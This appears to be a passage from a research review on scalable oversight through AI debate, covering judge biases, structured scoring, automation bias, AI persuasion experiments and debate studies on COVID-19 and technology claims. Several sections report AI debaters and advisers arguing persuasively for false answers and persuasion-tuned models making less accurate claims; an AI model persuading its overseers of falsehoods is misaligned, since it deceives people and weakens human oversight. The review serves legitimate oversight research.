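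Explaining a bias is often not enough to reduce it. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* tested a four-and-a-half-minute video that explained the easiness effect in detail. This effect is the tendency to find scientific claims more convincing after reading a simplified account, and the video did not reduce it. As with implicit-bias courses, people can learn about a bias without judging differently. The games worked better than the videos at first, probably because players got practice and saw their own mistakes. The equivalent for judges would be practice debates after which they learn the right answer.

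### Argument maps and structured scoring

Argument mapping is another skill that people learn by practice. A map is a diagram with the main claim at the top, the reasons for it underneath, and objections attached to the reasons they attack. Drawing one forces the reader to decide what each sentence is supposed to support. A point that a debater repeats five times appears only once on the map, and an unanswered objection is easy to see.

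Tim van Gelder and colleagues taught courses with argument-mapping software at the University of Melbourne. In *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning* (2004), they reported that students' scores on a standard critical thinking test rose by about 0.8 standard deviations in one semester, much more than in an ordinary course. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) taught mapping in small seminars at Princeton, and their students improved more than a comparison group on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Neither team randomly assigned students to courses, and the courses also included much practice and feedback, so the maps may explain only part of the improvement. The tests also use short, self-contained arguments that are not designed to deceive a particular reader.

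Structured scoring breaks the verdict into parts. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend that people list the questions that matter before they see the case, answer each one separately, and put off any overall opinion until the end. Otherwise, an early impression would influence the later answers. For example, a judge who has already decided that one debater is honest will probably read that debater's next quotation more generously.

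Kahneman first used the idea in the 1950s, when he redesigned the Israeli army's interviews with recruits. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, which predicted almost nothing. He had them ask factual questions about six traits and score each one before going on to the next. The total predicted soldiers' later performance much better. So did an intuitive overall rating, provided the interviewer gave it after scoring the traits. Research on hiring supports the general approach. Sackett and colleagues (2022) estimated that ratings from structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

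A judge of a debate could list the disputed facts, decide who is right about each and only then choose an answer. The judge shouldn't just count the points each side wins, because some points are stronger than others. Suppose one side has three weak arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the other has one strong argument with a ratio of 20. Together the weak arguments multiply the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4, so the side with the strong argument should win easily, but it would lose a count of points by three to one. Unless the judge scores the strength of each point, structured scoring will reward debaters for adding weak arguments.

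*Noise* deals mainly with random error, so scoring points separately should help most when there is no panel to average that error out. It will not help with a bias that affects each score in the same direction, such as a preference for technical language.

### Accountability

Judges might also do better if they have to explain their decisions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under certain conditions. Before people form an opinion, they must know that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should be well informed and have a legitimate reason to ask. It should also care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached their decision than about which decision they reached.

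People who have to justify their opinions tend to move towards their audience's view if they know it. If they learn that they must justify an opinion only after giving it, they tend to look for reasons they were right. So a company that asks judges to defend their verdicts to a manager who obviously hopes the new model did well may get worse verdicts than if it had asked for no explanation.

Accountability can also make people more susceptible to irrelevant information. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked people to predict a student's grades from useful information, such as hours of study, mixed with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details made people rely less on the useful information, especially when they expected to justify their predictions. They seem to have tried harder to use everything they had. A conscientious judge who expects to account for every argument could similarly give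 too much weight to a debater's padding.

### Payment for accuracy

In the pooled analysis of 30 experiments, payment was the only method that improved discrimination without changing how strict people were. Feedback, making people aware of bias, and reminders to think about accuracy had no significant effect. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues found a similar benefit from payment in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023). Offering Americans up to a dollar for correctly judging political headlines reduced the partisan gap in judgements by about 30%, mostly because people became more willing to accept true headlines that suited the other party.

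Paying people for correct answers helps much less when they don't know how to find them. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Enke and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that tend to produce anchoring and other biases. They offered no payment, an ordinary payment, or one worth more than a month's income for correct answers. The highest payment made students spend 40% longer on the problems but hardly improved their answers. Morewedge and colleagues warn that stronger incentives can even increase bias if people respond by applying a bad method more diligently.

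These results are consistent if money mainly stops people from giving answers they have reason to doubt. A partisan may suspect that an unwelcome headline is true and need only a small reward to say so, but a judge who can't tell which of two technical arguments is sound has no better answer to give. The judges in Liu and colleagues' plain debates did no better than chance despite the offer of a bonus.

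Organisers can only pay for accuracy on questions whose answers they eventually learn, but scalable oversight is meant for questions that people can't check. One solution is to mix in debates with known answers without telling judges which ones they are. Paying judges for agreeing with each other would be easier, but it would reward them for guessing the majority's answer, even when the majority shares a bias.

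### What forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence that some people are reliably better at difficult judgements comes from forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which teams predicted world events, such as elections and conflicts. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. It measured their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities they gave and the outcomes, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.8 has an error of 0.2² = 0.04, and a forecast of 0.3 has an error of 0.7² = 0.49.

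*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) studied 743 of these volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Some were consistently better than others. The best forecasters tended to score higher on tests of reasoning, know more about politics and be more open to changing their minds. They also spent longer on questions, updated their forecasts more often and saw forecasting as a skill that needed practice.

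Each year the project put the top 2% of forecasters into teams and called them superforecasters. As a group they stayed ahead, which would not have happened if they had only been lucky. However, Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 30% of them dropped out of the top group the following year. Working in strong teams also helped them, so their later success was not due to individual talent alone.

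Training helped ordinary forecasters too. Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that a course of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of the tournament's four years. Among other things, the course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. The gain was modest but required little training. Because the forecasters then made real predictions over many months, their scores are better evidence than a quiz at the end of a lesson.

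### Looking for skilled debate judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell propose a similar search for "superjudges", people researchers could find, train or form into teams to judge debates. Since debate may amplify weaknesses as well as strengths, they suspect that it works only with judges above some threshold of ability. If so, a small improvement in the judges could determine whether debate works. They admit that this is only an intuition, and that the threshold might vary a lot between questions.

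Finding such people takes more debates than one might expect. A judge who is right 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 debates right, so if researchers test 200 judges of this kind, about ten will look excellent through luck. Skill shows up as a correlation between judges' scores on two separate sets of debates. With *n* debates in each set, this correlation should be roughly

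*v* / (*v* + *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the judges' average accuracy and *v* is the variance in their true accuracy. If the average is 65% and true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is only 0.18 with 20 debates per set and 0.69 with 200. Experiments in which each person judges one debate, like that of Liu and colleagues, cannot identify skilled judges at all.

Irving and Askell suggest several ways to screen judges, such as comparing their verdicts with those of experts, other judges or people who had more time. Comparison with other judges is the cheapest but would favour people who share the majority's mistakes. Researchers would have to test any such method on questions with known answers, and could not be sure that it also works on questions whose answers are unknown.

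That hope depends on whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. Expertise often doesn't carry over. Morewedge and colleagues note that weather forecasters give accurate probabilities of rain but are overconfident about general knowledge, and that philosophers trained in logic are as inconsistent about similar moral dilemmas as other academics. Irving and Askell reply that judging an argument is different from knowing a subject, so skill at judging might transfer where expertise doesn't.

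Research on misinformation gives some support to the idea of a general ability. In *Susceptibility to Online Misinformation*, which combined 31 experiments with 11,561 people, those who scored higher on analytical thinking were better at telling true news from false. According to a news release on EurekAlert!, these people were also more prone to partisan bias. This conflicts with the replications in which people who were good with numbers showed no more political bias than others, so organisers should measure both accuracy and partisanship when they choose judges for political questions.

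None of this shows that skill at judging debates is stable or carries across subjects. Forecasters can look things up and revise their answers for months, whereas a judge has one transcript, half of which may come from someone trying to mislead them. Irving and Askell listed the question as open in 2019, and UK AISI still lists a related one, whether giving less weight to poorly calibrated raters would improve AI training. Researchers could settle Irving and Askell's question by having the same people judge a few hundred debates with known answers in each of several subjects, and checking whether the best judges in one subject are also the best in the others.

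## Deference to AI advice and persuasion by AI

Even a judge with a good record may do badly with an AI adviser, because the judge must also decide how far to rely on it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving due weight to contrary evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

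Automation bias can lead to confirmation bias. A judge may accept an answer because an AI system gave it, and then read later evidence as support for it, as people tend to do with any belief they already hold. Hiding the source might prevent the automation bias, but it wouldn't help a judge who already believes the answer.

### When deference makes sense

When questions have two possible answers, overruling an AI adviser raises accuracy only if the judge's objections are right more than half the time. Suppose the adviser is right on 75 of 100 such questions and the judge overrules it on 30. If 15 of these objections are correct, the judge fixes 15 errors and creates 15 new ones, so accuracy stays at 75%. With 18 correct objections it rises to 81%, and with 10 it falls to 65%.

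This is harder than it sounds, because the adviser gives three times as many right answers as wrong ones. To break even, the judge has to reject wrong answers three times as often as right ones, here 60% of them against 20%. For an adviser with accuracy *a*, overruling helps only if

share of wrong answers rejected / share of right answers rejected > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The required ratio is 3 for an adviser that is right 75% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. As advisers improve, judges need to be much better at telling right advice from wrong to improve on the adviser's accuracy.

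A judge who knows little about the subject should therefore usually defer. If the judge is right 55% of the time and errs independently of the adviser, the judge will be right in only about 29% of the cases where they disagree. But a judge who always defers catches none of the adviser's errors. If developers used that judge's verdicts as a training reward, the model would earn the same reward for wrong answers as for right ones.

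Researchers therefore need to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a common measure of automation bias, which counts how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test must also check whether people leave correct AI output unchanged.

People can also be too sceptical of AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with a sample from the US Military Academy on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it could not show how often people miss problems that the AI doesn't mention.

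### Checking an adviser that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people could improve on an adviser of this kind. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each question's two possible answers, questioned a language model for as long as they liked, and then gave new probabilities. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. They told participants only that the model was right most of the time.

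Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This is a version of the "consider the opposite" technique in which the model supplies the reasons.

Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's original answers. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reading both arguments made people defer less, and they did better on questions the model had got wrong. However, Recchia and colleagues had not planned that last comparison, so it needs a new test.

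The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model had originally been wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. Looking for contradictions would work less well against a model that was consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

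The second study gave people more time and let them check the facts. It recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read the model's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. The model was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received the model's suggestions for what to look up.

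The suggestions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a layperson in a useful direction. People who received them also became slightly less willing to accept the model's correct answers, without becoming more sceptical of its wrong ones.

On average, online research made both groups more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, since people who found support for any part of the model's reasoning may have taken it as support for the conclusion. The questions the model got wrong may also be ones on which online sources are misleading. To separate these explanations, researchers could have a large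 group look up the same questions without seeing the model's answer.

The study's group without AI advice had only ten people. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. The advice may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest, and it seems to have pulled people's scores towards the model's accuracy. A panel of judges who all read the same advice would probably share many of its mistakes.

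The first study used GPT-3.5 and the second GPT-4, both now several generations old. The 2026 conference version of *Confirmation Bias* also cautions that its results cover only simple protocols and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

### What earlier successes depended on

These results conflict with an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on exam-style knowledge questions, people sent more messages when they ended up wrong (5.6 on average) than when they ended up right (4.5). A repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern, but it did not appear on reading-comprehension questions.

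The researchers suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose someone knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model gets 60% right whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they can get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68% right. But if the model's 60% includes every question the person can answer, together they still get only 60%. A gain that comes from combining different knowledge will shrink as models learn more, and it doesn't show that people can find flaws in an argument.

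The reanalysis can't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions would also produce both longer conversations and more mistakes.

### Human-AI teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments comparing human-AI teams with people and AI systems working alone. On average, teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Teams did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, as one would expect if people often reject good advice for bad reasons.

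Most of those systems were not generative AI. *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone), covers 420 papers on generative AI that AI agents found and analysed. Teams of people and AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI by itself. Teams tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

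Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. On questions where the model had low confidence, people were right 28.4% of the time alone and 38.3% after seeing its two most likely answers with explanations. The model scored 37.7%. Nearly all the benefit came from people accepting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The difficulty that Recchia and colleagues found therefore persisted with a newer model.

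In the larger set of questions, people had few chances to correct the model, because it was wrong and they were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Letting either the model or the people answer each question, depending on which seemed more reliable, raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met a list of legal requirements. Those with AI help generally did better than both unaided reviewers and the AI alone, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. Splitting a decision into specific requirements may make errors easier to find, which is also an aim of structured scoring.

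*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) explains mathematically why results differ. An ideal Bayesian would never lose accuracy by consulting an AI, but real people may not notice that the AI's evidence overlaps with their own, and so count the shared evidence twice. In the model, such mistakes can make a team less accurate even as its AI becomes more capable.

### Learning whom to trust

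People might learn from experience when to trust an adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions on subjects such as physics and probability. In the first experiment, 123 students answered the questions alone and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. For the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model always argued against the student's original answer.

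The model persuaded 95% of students when its earlier answers had all been right. It persuaded 61% even when students had just seen it get all four earlier questions wrong. The researchers had chosen a final question that each student was unsure about, which probably made persuasion easier.

When students in later experiments received no feedback, a model that had always been right persuaded them no more than one that had always been wrong. Judges doing scalable oversight will often lack feedback too, because nobody can tell them the answer. Mixing in debates with known answers would give them some, though an AI's reliability might differ between those questions and the hard ones.

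Students were also no better at resisting false arguments than true ones. On the final question of the first experiment, the model succeeded 82% of the time when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Across the experiments, true arguments succeeded more often than false ones only among people already confident in their own answer.

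### Reducing over-reliance

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that this reduces over-reliance, but that people prefer systems that don't require it. But in the experiments by Recchia and Jones, all participants recorded an answer or a probability before getting advice, and many still followed bad advice. Those experiments had no comparison group that skipped this step, so they don't show how much it helped.

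Organisers could also delay the advice until the judge has read the other evidence. In a debate, that would mean not telling the judge the model's own answer until after the verdict. But Recchia and colleagues point out that judges may guess it. For example, if the question is whether a model is safe, a judge can assume that the model's answer is yes. Expecting that answer could bias how the judge reads the evidence.

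Stated uncertainty helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, so it gave people little guidance about when to step in.

Explaining an AI's recommendations to people has mixed effects. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong, and did not improve accuracy beyond showing the AI's answer and confidence. In the 2026 meta-analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Both results would make sense if explanations mainly increase acceptance, which raises accuracy when the AI is usually right but doesn't help people find its errors.

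*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is much easier than solving the problem. Verified quotations in a debate could have this effect. Correcting the AI should also be easy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort.

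### How persuasive AI systems are

An adviser may also try to change the judge's mind. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a social or political question online for about ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each person a side and either a human opponent or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, politics and other details. Everyone rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

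When GPT-4 had personal details about a participant, the odds that the participant would agree more with its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked those details. Without the details, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human opponent's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The article originally reported that GPT-4 was also more persuasive with the details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected an error in that calculation in a 2026 author correction, and the difference is not significant (*P* = 0.07). The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than human opponents without them, but it does not show that the details were the reason.

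Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested personalisation on a much larger scale. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models, and personalisation added less than half a percentage point to the average change in opinion. Telling models to use facts and evidence had a larger effect than personalisation, moving people by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 when models were simply told to be persuasive. Additional training could raise persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

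The most persuasive methods often made the models less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to emphasise information, only 62% of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind, and used it to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. Among open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. This resembles training debaters on judges' verdicts, except that nobody argued the other side.

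False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. Models seem to persuade by making many claims, and to make more mistakes when they produce more of them.

In a follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with skilled people. They report that AI moved political opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' performance. But when the researchers made the AI write about 50 words per message at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits reduced its factual claims from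 about 37 per conversation to 12.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive in these conversations. People were barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). The effects mostly faded, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

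Policy questions don't have known right answers, so these experiments can't show whether people ended up closer to the truth. The experiments by Jones and colleagues provide more direct evidence about this. Those experiments, and the conversations in which AI promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it countered them, suggest that a lone AI can often persuade people of something false.

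### When an opponent can reply

In most of these experiments, the only person who could challenge the AI was the one it was trying to persuade. The participants in Salvi's experiment argued back, but they were ordinary people defending a side they might not believe, and no separate judge heard both cases. In a debate, an opponent who may know as much as the speaker looks for errors.

Experiments with a lone AI persuader measure how far an unopposed argument moves a judge, but the outcome of a debate depends on how persuasive each argument remains after the other side criticizes it. Suppose that a lone AI's argument multiplies the odds of its answer by 4, whether or not the answer is true. An undecided judge will then give that answer a probability of 0.8. If two such arguments for opposing answers appear side by side without criticism, they cancel out and the judge is back at 0.5. If the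 honest debater's criticisms reduce the dishonest argument's factor from 4 to 1.5, while the dishonest debater's criticisms reduce the honest argument's factor only from 4 to 3, the odds of the right answer are 3 / 1.5 = 2, a probability of 0.67. If the dishonest debater were the better critic by the same margin, the probability would be 0.33.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs, which is some reason to expect honesty to help. But people don't always follow a correct adviser. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with two AI teammates. When one teammate agreed with a person's wrong answer and the other was correct, people failed to rely on the correct one 64.5% of the time. An honest debater may face the same problem when a judge already leans the wrong way and another AI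 system agrees with the judge.

The number of claims also matters more when someone has to answer them. A debater that makes 37 claims in one exchange may leave its opponent too little room to check them all and still make its own case. A word limit would reduce this problem but also leave less space for the reply.

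## Experiments on whether AI debate corrects mistaken judges

Most early experiments on debate used questions that the judges had no opinion about. Two recent projects recorded what judges believed before the debate, so their results include judges who started out wrong.

### Earlier experiments with hidden texts

In two 2022 papers, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) allowed longer debates about stories hidden from the judges, who answered more accurately with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from judges but used language models as debaters. Debate helped again, and human judges were right up to 88% of the time.

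When a debate is about a story the judge can't read, it helps mainly by telling the judge what is in the story, and the judge has no mistaken belief to give up. But someone who has believed for years that masks don't work already has reasons for the wrong answer, and a debater who defends it can appeal to those reasons. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it supplies missing information, and less when the judge has to revise a belief.

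### Contested claims about COVID-19 and climate change

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 to find judges with firm opinions. They chose 68, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

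The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. A general opinion about masks isn't enough to judge a claim like this, and someone who believes in masks could easily get it wrong.

In each session, the judge first called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one verdict. The models could cite reliable and unreliable web pages, but the judges could not read these pages. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

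| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise a larger figure for mainstream judges, 15.2 points, but this is the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, and half of it arose because consultancy made these judges less accurate. Among sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. A test of whether debate's advantage over consultancy differed between the two groups was also inconclusive (*p* = 0.13).

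The sceptics started with 62% of their answers right, almost as many as the mainstream judges. This is partly because many of the claims, such as those about whether men or women develop more antibodies, have little to do with what divides the two groups. The sceptics' average gain therefore doesn't measure how well debate corrects false beliefs.

Mistaken judges were harder to correct when they were more confident. After a debate, 61.5% of initially wrong judges with confidence below 40 switched to the right answer, compared with 33.3% of those with confidence above 70. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of those above 70, but the difference from debate could be due to chance.

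Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Their Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, in which they heard a single adviser. Someone who always reports 50% scores 0.25, which is better than the judges' score after consultancy.

The comparison between debate and consultancy was not randomised. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 for debate, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Accuracy before the debates was only about two points higher than before consultancy, so the chosen judges probably didn't know much more about the claims. But they may have been better at weighing arguments, and they had already practised during consultancy, which could explain some of debate's apparent advantage.

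The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges who assessed claims about climate change. It reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10% across the COVID-19 and climate claims. The COVID-19 result is at the top of that range, so the advantage on climate was probably smaller.

### Mistaken beliefs about technology

Carro and colleagues wrote claims that about half of their judges would get wrong. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. For each development, they wrote a true and a false general belief, and ten pairs of specific statements that fit those beliefs.

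In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one is that it funded research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable. People who think nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false statement. Across the human experiments, people's general beliefs matched their specific answers 67% of the time.

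Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements, writing three turns of up to 100 words. Each had to stay consistent with the general belief that matched its statement. The debater with the false statement about American policy had to maintain that supersonic airliners didn't exist, while its opponent could point to Concorde. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy. Of the 507 people in the project, 92 took part in the main debate experiment and 80 in consultancy. The table again gives the percentage of correct answers.

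| General belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| False | 20.0 | 44.4 | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| All | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

The overall rise with debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), and consultancy had no significant effect. People with the false general belief gained the most from debate, but they still chose the wrong statement more than half the time. The gain was not significant in either belief group alone.

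Most of these people held their mistaken views weakly. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics partly so that participants would have weak prior beliefs, and average confidence before the debate was only 58 out of 100. The results may not apply to someone who has defended the wrong answer for years.

### How much was recovery from a bad start?

Judges in the main experiment were right 41.3% of the time before the debate, which is worse than guessing, and 57.6% of the time after it. More than half of this 16-point gain only brought them up to 50%, the accuracy expected from tossing a coin. The final figure has a 95% interval of about 47 to 67%, so this group alone does not establish that people judge these debates better than chance.

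But coin tossing would switch people from right to wrong at the same rate as from wrong to right. In the experiment, 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong switched to the right answer (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one (11%). A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, which suggests that something in the debates was moving people towards the right answer.

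The low starting point was probably due to chance, since judges in the other experiments started near 50%. In two of those experiments, people also gave a verdict on a debate before discussing it with anyone. When they are added to the main group, the total is 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points (95% interval about 5 to 16). Their final accuracy is clearly above 50%. This estimate is better than the original 16 points because it uses more than three times as many people and their starting accuracy was more typical.

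### Correcting wrong answers and protecting right ones

Carro and colleagues compared people's accuracy before and after each protocol, but they do not report a direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. A significant gain in one group and no significant gain in another do not establish that the groups differ. Their published counts allow three rough comparisons:

| Comparison | Debate's advantage (points) | 95% interval |
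|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy, main debate group | 9 | −6 to 24 |
| Change in accuracy, main debate group | 19 | 2 to 36 |
| Change in accuracy, all 324 debate judges | 13 | −3 to 28 |

The second comparison favors the main group because that group started low. Debate was probably better than consultancy, but the consultancy group had only 80 people, which is too few to be sure. The difference was clearer in the COVID-19 experiment, but its debate judges were a selected group.

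Debate's advantage comes from nearly the same source in both experiments. The next table separates people who were wrong at first from those who were right. The COVID-19 counts are calculated from Rahman and colleagues' published percentages.

| Experiment | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
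| Technology, debate | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Technology, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Consultancy corrected mistaken judges about as often as debate did. Debate did better overall because it misled far fewer of the judges who were already right.

The COVID-19 results suggest why. Judges who disagreed with a consultant switched to its answer 75% of the time when the consultant was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong. A lone consultant thus strongly influences judges whether or not it is right. An opponent reduces this influence, which protects judges from false arguments but also makes true ones less effective.

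Debate corrected between a third and a half of the mistaken judges in these experiments. There is no evidence yet that it corrects more of them than a single adviser who is wrong half the time.

Whether debate helps overall then depends on how many judges start out right. If *p* is the share who do, *c* is the share of wrong answers that debate corrects and *m* is the share of right answers that it turns into wrong ones, then

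change in accuracy = *c* × (1 − *p*) − *m* × *p*

This is positive only while *p* is below *c* / (*c* + *m*). With the rates in the table, the limit is about 75% for the COVID-19 claims and 69% for the technology claims. Better-informed judges would probably be harder to mislead, which would raise the limit. Even so, if a judge already knows most of the answers, a debate can correct only a few mistakes and could overturn more correct answers.

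### Confidence and related claims

In the technology experiments, consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, and from 58 to 68 after debate.

Judges who were more confident after a debate tended to be right more often. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of those given with confidence of at least 75 and 75% of those given with confidence of at least 85. About 28% of answers were given with confidence of at least 85. People who had been less confident before the debate also seemed to gain more from it, by about 4 points, but this difference was not statistically significant. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, so an organiser who wants to rely on it should first check it on similar questions with known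 answers.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changed people's beliefs beyond the statement debated. After reading a debate, 89 people answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

These people were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on their first question. The researchers take the similarity to the main result of 57.6% as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the difference between 58.4% and 57.6% could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, and the 95% interval for the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

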